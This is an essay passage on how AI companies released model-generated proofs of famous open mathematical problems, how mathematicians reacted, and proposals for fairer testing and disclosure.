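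An average computing time can hide large differences between results. If one result took 300 hours and the other 371 took 2.2 hours each, the average would still be three hours. This matters because OpenAI lists two results that did not follow its standard procedure, so neither is good evidence of what a single prompt can achieve. One is the proof about the zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability. The other proves the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about geometric shapes defined by equations, for a special family of these shapes called CM abelian varieties.

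OpenAI did best at reporting failures. Wilton complains that the company disclosed neither its failure rate nor how it chose problems. He seems to be right about the choice of problems, but readers can estimate the failure rate from the figure of about 4,000. That figure fully meets AGMAI's request only if the unsolved problems were about as hard as the solved ones.

The ten summaries of the model's reasoning have the same weakness as the August walkthroughs. OpenAI calls them reasoning traces, a label that Leech and colleagues call spurious because the texts are compressed summaries of the attempts. AGMAI had asked only for summaries, so the problem is mainly the label and how few summaries there are.

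### What specialists thought of the mathematics

Specialists were most impressed by the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, posted that it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

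Leech and colleagues separate the importance of this proof from its originality. They quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who calls it a "very strong intermediate result" that nobody expected to see without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and another reader they quote found "nothing much" original in it.

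The release also covered an unusual range of problems. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, found almost all of that field's major open problems on the list. One concerned Thompson's group F, a much-studied group that Wu had asked ChatGPT about many times without success. Some of Wu's colleagues still said that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important, a stage Wu had "already passed".

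Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The ranking is rough evidence of importance because no panel of specialists made it. They count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement by argument, and these arguments may contain methods that other mathematicians can reuse.

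TechSpot adds that OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, without a full solution to any of them.

### Whether people can read the papers

Wilton had only glanced at the papers when he wrote that their quality varied "wildly". He cares about more than a dozen of the solved problems, and he expected checking and digesting the papers on those to take months.

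In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's opinion of one paper, but such a paper should be easiest to read for an expert who likes the problem.

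Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the papers, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". That is poor evidence of an error, because a weaker model may reject a correct argument that it cannot follow. But the response shows why readers cannot rely on a public chatbot to explain or check these papers.

By October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had repaired 14 papers in addition to the three it withdrew. Together these are about 2.4% of the 722. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics, and OpenAI's public version history makes them easy to find. But few people could have read much of the release in four days, so the figure is a poor guide to how many errors remained. Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that OpenAI had properly checked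 all the results.

The amount of reading is itself a problem, since a person who spent a week on each paper would need about fourteen years to finish. AGMAI's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. Aaronson expects that if specialists come to understand the new ideas, they will find further uses for them, some practical. The value of the release therefore depends partly on whether specialists can read the papers.

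The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) denies that the release advances mathematics at all. It calls the publication of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Reactions to individual papers give good support to its criticism of the scholarship, but its denial of any advance is much harder to defend, because a correct proof of a long-standing conjecture is an advance even if its first write-up is bad.

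### Releases after October

In their later releases, OpenAI and Anthropic followed some of the recommendations, particularly the one about formalization, but none of the best-known releases clearly followed all of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. Anthropic worked on the presentation and reported how many tokens its model had used, as AGMAI asks, but it did not name the model or explain how it chose the problem. AGMAI also asks companies to state exactly what they have formalized, a request meant for cases like OpenAI's refutation, where the Lean proof covers a weaker bound than the paper.

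Alpöge's release of the Riemann hypothesis proof in November was better in some respects, because readers knew whom to ask and he described how he and Claude had worked. But the Lean code came without the readable paper that AGMAI asks for. Neither of AGMAI's two paths fits this case neatly, because a mathematician guided the work but did not lead all of it.

OpenAI published six papers and Lean code with its December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Specialists have only begun to study the papers, so it is too early to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise of better exposition and citations. It is also unclear how many comparable problems either company tried and failed to solve before these successes.

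### How to read such a paper

A reader who wants to know whether the mathematics is right, or what the model can do, can start with a few checks.

- If there is Lean code, compare its formal statement with the theorem in the paper. A match is strong evidence that the theorem is true, even if the written argument is unclear or contains a mistake.
- If there is no Lean code, look at the version history and at any other new papers on which the proof depends, because an error in one of them could undermine it.
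- Search for earlier work before treating an idea as new. The absence of a citation may only mean that nobody looked.
- Treat the theorem as evidence that the company's model, staff and software could together produce the proof. To credit the model alone, look for the prompts and for any hints or edits that people supplied.
- Look for the number of attempts and the computing used before judging how often the model would succeed.
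- Use a summary of the model's reasoning to understand the proof. It is much weaker evidence of how the model found the proof, unless the company also publishes the original output.

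## Whether companies should test unreleased models on open problems

Three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration that calls AI companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark" detrimental to mathematics. Tao explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for a wide consultation. They accept that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, but object to what the companies use it for.

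### Why the medallists object

Famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because existing methods had failed on them, so anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, ideally until it could go into a textbook. The signatories believe mathematicians come to understand a subject through this long process, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for that understanding.

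Once someone has marked the answer to a capability test right or wrong, the company has learned what it wanted to know about its model and has little reason to study the proof. If models produce solutions faster than people can study them, people's understanding will fall behind the number of solved problems.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. For example, a hospital could ask a model for the fastest operating schedule and get a correct answer that fails if one patient arrives late. Someone has to understand the mathematics well enough to ask for a schedule that tolerates delays.

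The medallists also worry about students. Supervisors often suggest problems mainly for the skills students will gain by working on them, and a company's test can suddenly make such a problem unavailable. The declaration warns that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground". Daniel Litt sees a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

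Timothy Gowers did not sign the declaration, but he agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the gaps between them, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He found that higher powers also lead to a constant after enough repetitions of this step. For *n*th powers the constant is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he later met them in class.

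The story also shows a limit of the medallists' argument. Leonhard Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, but his proof did Gowers no harm because Gowers had not heard of it. A problem can therefore remain a good exercise after someone has solved it. A published solution harms a doctoral student more, because a thesis needs new results. Universities could reduce that harm by changing what they accept as a thesis.

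The more often tests succeed, the faster they use up open problems. In October OpenAI claimed full solutions to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had tried. Ten such runs, each solving 6% of the remaining problems, would leave 54% of the original set unsolved. Better models would use up the problems faster, although new proofs also raise new questions.

### How far Goodhart's law applies

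Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. If a government judges schools by exam scores, teachers may drill pupils on past questions, raising scores without teaching them more. The number of solved problems was a good measure of human understanding when people had to understand a problem to solve it. Companies now aim at solutions directly, so the number can rise without anyone understanding more.

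Testing models on open problems differs in several ways from drilling pupils on past exam questions. Pupils who have memorised past questions have gained little of use outside the exam, but a correct proof settles its question however a company found it. Solved problems also still measure mathematical ability, which is what the companies want to know about. A model that proves a famous theorem without help must be good at mathematics, even if its makers were aiming for that theorem. Solved problems are no longer a useful measure of mathematicians' own progress, but the companies never used them for that.

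A better exam would largely solve the schools' problem, but a better measure of mathematical progress would not give students back the problems that models had solved. This part of the complaint is closer to overfishing, because each company benefits from the problems its models solve while everyone has fewer left to work on. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and AGMAI uses the word for the harm mathematicians suffer when companies treat the release of results as marketing.

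The measure would need replacing even if companies stopped their tests, because public models can now prove theorems too. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, describes the change with two terms from Tao. Under "proof scarcity", hard proofs were rare, and journals, careers and doctoral programmes developed to reward them. Under "proof abundance", explaining results and exploring the mathematics around them become the more valuable work.

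### Replies to the declaration

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, points out that mathematicians made proofs a target long before AI companies did. Departments count papers, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it strange to reward output for decades and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to call for different rewards.

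He also thinks they look naive when they complain that companies have different goals, because nobody had reason to expect anything else. This is less convincing, since criticism can change what a company does even if its goals stay commercial, as the declaration did. According to Hairer, OpenAI's response to it was the original impetus for AGMAI. Doğan is right about the rewards, but even if a department stopped counting papers, it would still have students whose problems a company had solved.

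In the other response in the pair, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding has always changed with the available tools, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then computer-assisted proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, so Nguyen sees machine-checked proofs as an addition to their tools. He compares famous problems to finding longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge but which people can now do with a satellite receiver and no expertise.

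The longitude example supports using a result without understanding it only when somebody else does understand it. Engineers know how satellite navigation works and can repair or extend it. If nobody understands a proof, nobody can say which other problems its method would solve. The proof classifying the finite simple groups is a closer precedent, although specialists understood its separate parts. Nguyen's reply also doesn't explain how students would become experts if models solved the problems that students used to train on.

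Gowers objects to the way the declaration ranks the goals of mathematics. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, ranging from people who solve problems mainly as a way to understand, to people who seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He worries that the declaration tells a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

This is a disagreement about values, and much of the medallists' case still stands. Someone who loves solving problems also loses something when a model solves them first. Gowers agrees that mathematics is in a crisis. He says he is not joining an opposing camp, and he worries that mathematicians might become bitterly divided. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him. Twelve days after his post, AGMAI, whose nine members include Gowers, asked companies to stop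 the tests, so his refusal to sign was hardly an endorsement of them.

### The request to stop

AGMAI opens its September recommendations by saying that it does not endorse testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use, and by asking companies to stop. The rest of the document covers how companies that continue should release their results. Read literally, the request also applies to hard problems with known answers, but it makes most sense for open problems, because mathematics loses nothing when a model solves a problem that a person has already solved.

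Even if every company stopped testing unreleased models on open problems, customers could try the models on those problems after release. Any customer could do this with GPT-6 Astra, for example, once OpenAI had released it. A stop would therefore affect who solves a problem first more than whether a model solves it.

That is why access matters so much to the dispute. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* describes unreleased models as a significant advantage for researchers at the companies that develop them. A university mathematician may spend two years on a problem, only for a company employee to solve it first with no advantage except earlier access to the model. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, summarises AGMAI's argument as a call for fair access so that world science does not split into ranks. Capucci (2026) interprets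 AGMAI as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

OpenAI replied indirectly a week later, in an October announcement that does not mention the request. In it, the company calls continued evaluation of internal models on mathematics and other sciences important because it speeds up the development of tools for those fields. This is a good reason to test models on mathematics, but it does not explain why a test needs thousands of open problems, or why the mathematicians who will use the tools cannot help test them.

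The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), founded in September, wants mathematicians to avoid the companies altogether. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that the association had 1,008 members on October 21, of whom 654, or about 65%, did not use AI in their research. A month earlier, nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the medallists' milder declaration.

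The Association for Human Mathematics says the AI industry chose mathematics to advertise its products, whatever the consequences for the subject. In its *Statements* (2026), it accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's "central premise" by publishing the October results. The accusation is only partly fair. OpenAI did cite AGMAI's advice but passed over the request at the top of it. However, OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 of the problems before AGMAI made the request, and AGMAI wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI's stated intention to continue is stronger evidence that it disregarded the request.

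In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, Hofer (2026) opposes such withdrawal, arguing that it will not prevent the development of mathematical AI and will leave the decisions to companies, engineers and government agencies. As an example of what participation can achieve, he cites a report that Japan joined a US Department of Energy programme on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority.

But a single mathematician who joins a company's project has much less to bargain with than Japan's government, which has resources to offer. A large boycott might achieve more, since companies recruit mathematicians and value their approval. The association is also still involved in some decisions, with working groups preparing proposals on teaching, hiring and journals. Mathematicians have more control over these than over OpenAI.

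### What the public learns from the tests

Tests on open problems also give people outside mathematics a warning of how fast AI is improving. On September 16, a group of 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and states that none of the signatories has significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians in particular should speak up because people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but mathematicians can judge the progress for themselves.

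Much of the evidence the medallists can judge, including the first news of a model stronger than Astra, comes from the tests they criticise. Questions with known answers would give a weaker warning, because the best systems now solve most of them. Open problems are among the few mathematical tests that leading models still usually fail, which is a good reason to use some open problems.

This is a much weaker reason to use thousands of problems. Measuring a success rate of about 6% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 560 problems, because √(0.06 × 0.94 / 560) ≈ 0.01. OpenAI's 4,000 problems reduced the standard error to about 0.4 points. At the October rate, a test with 560 problems would have produced about 33 full solutions instead of 234, and an official reading the score would have learned almost as much.

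A larger run is more likely to find a rare, spectacular success, which can reveal more than an average score, but a company can also look for such successes by adding a few famous problems to the smaller set. Publishing the score while keeping the proofs secret would not help, since students could then spend months on problems that a model had already solved.

### What the alternatives would cost

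Much of the unfairness would disappear if companies let mathematicians use a new model as soon as their own staff tried it on open problems. Leech and colleagues estimated that an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. At that price per attempt, giving 10,000 mathematicians ten attempts each would cost $10 million to $100 million. The company would also have to make an unfinished model safe for outsiders and accept that rivals would soon learn what it could do. OpenAI wrote in September that it was still working out how to deploy such abilities more broadly. The free ChatGPT access it promised to scientists in August does not cover internal models.

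If companies gave mathematicians access to unreleased models, mathematicians could choose the problems. Someone who picks a question from their own field is also more likely to follow the proof and recognise borrowed ideas in it. But 10,000 people with a powerful model could use up open problems faster than a company's staff, and they would be racing one another. Access would make the competition fairer, but it would not protect students' problems.

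Problem sets made for testing would protect mathematicians who are working on open problems, because a person has already solved each question. First Proof uses problems of this kind. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that its organisers required access and transparency from participants in the second round. A company that wanted to include its internal models would have to let outsiders run them or supervise the test, and it would give up the chance to announce a major new theorem.

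Refereeing the models' answers would take up expert mathematicians' time. First Proof needs about thirty referees for ten questions, so a set of 560 would need nearly 1,700. A good test can also encourage the race between AI developers. *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, a mathematician's blog post, makes this objection to Epoch AI's benchmark, calling it "extremely dangerous" because it gives developers an attractive goal. The objection applies at least as strongly to open problems, which offer developers fame as well as a score.

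Companies and mathematicians could also agree on a list of open problems for testing. The 68 Erdős conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for this purpose are a small example. People could nominate questions that no student depends on, and companies would report every attempt. The list should name the problems companies may try rather than those they must avoid, because a list of protected problems would show rivals where researchers expect progress. A rumour of progress was enough for OpenAI to set its agents to work on the Millennium problems.

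Mathematicians would have to spend some time making such a list, and they would argue over what to include. Companies would no longer be free to surprise people by proving a famous theorem, and each would have to trust the others. If OpenAI kept to the list and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would get the publicity. The agreement would therefore need every leading company to join, and some way to notice a breach. Noticing one might not be so hard, since a company that broke the agreement for publicity would have to announce its result.

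Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry after a summit at Harvard on October 22–23. They recommend lasting partnerships among the three sectors, "guided by the mathematics community", to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. They do not ask companies to stop testing in any of their ten main recommendations.

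Universities would have to do much of the work. The report recommends that departments give credit for clear explanations, new conjectures and work on shared libraries, as well as for new theorems. It also recommends that they value a person's independent proof or partial progress when AI has produced overlapping work, which would help doctoral students whose problems a model has just solved. The report says these changes may temporarily burden staff. It also suggests that job applicants might leave future plans out of their research statements, presumably because such plans now go out of date quickly.

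*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes a similar move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. It suggests that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring. These methods take more time than counting papers, but a candidate cannot do well in them by submitting a model's proof that the candidate doesn't understand.

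How much a company would give up depends on what "guided" means. A company would lose speed and some control over its own research if mathematicians could veto a test run or choose the problems it used, but it could join the partnership and go on testing as before if they could only advise, as AGMAI does.
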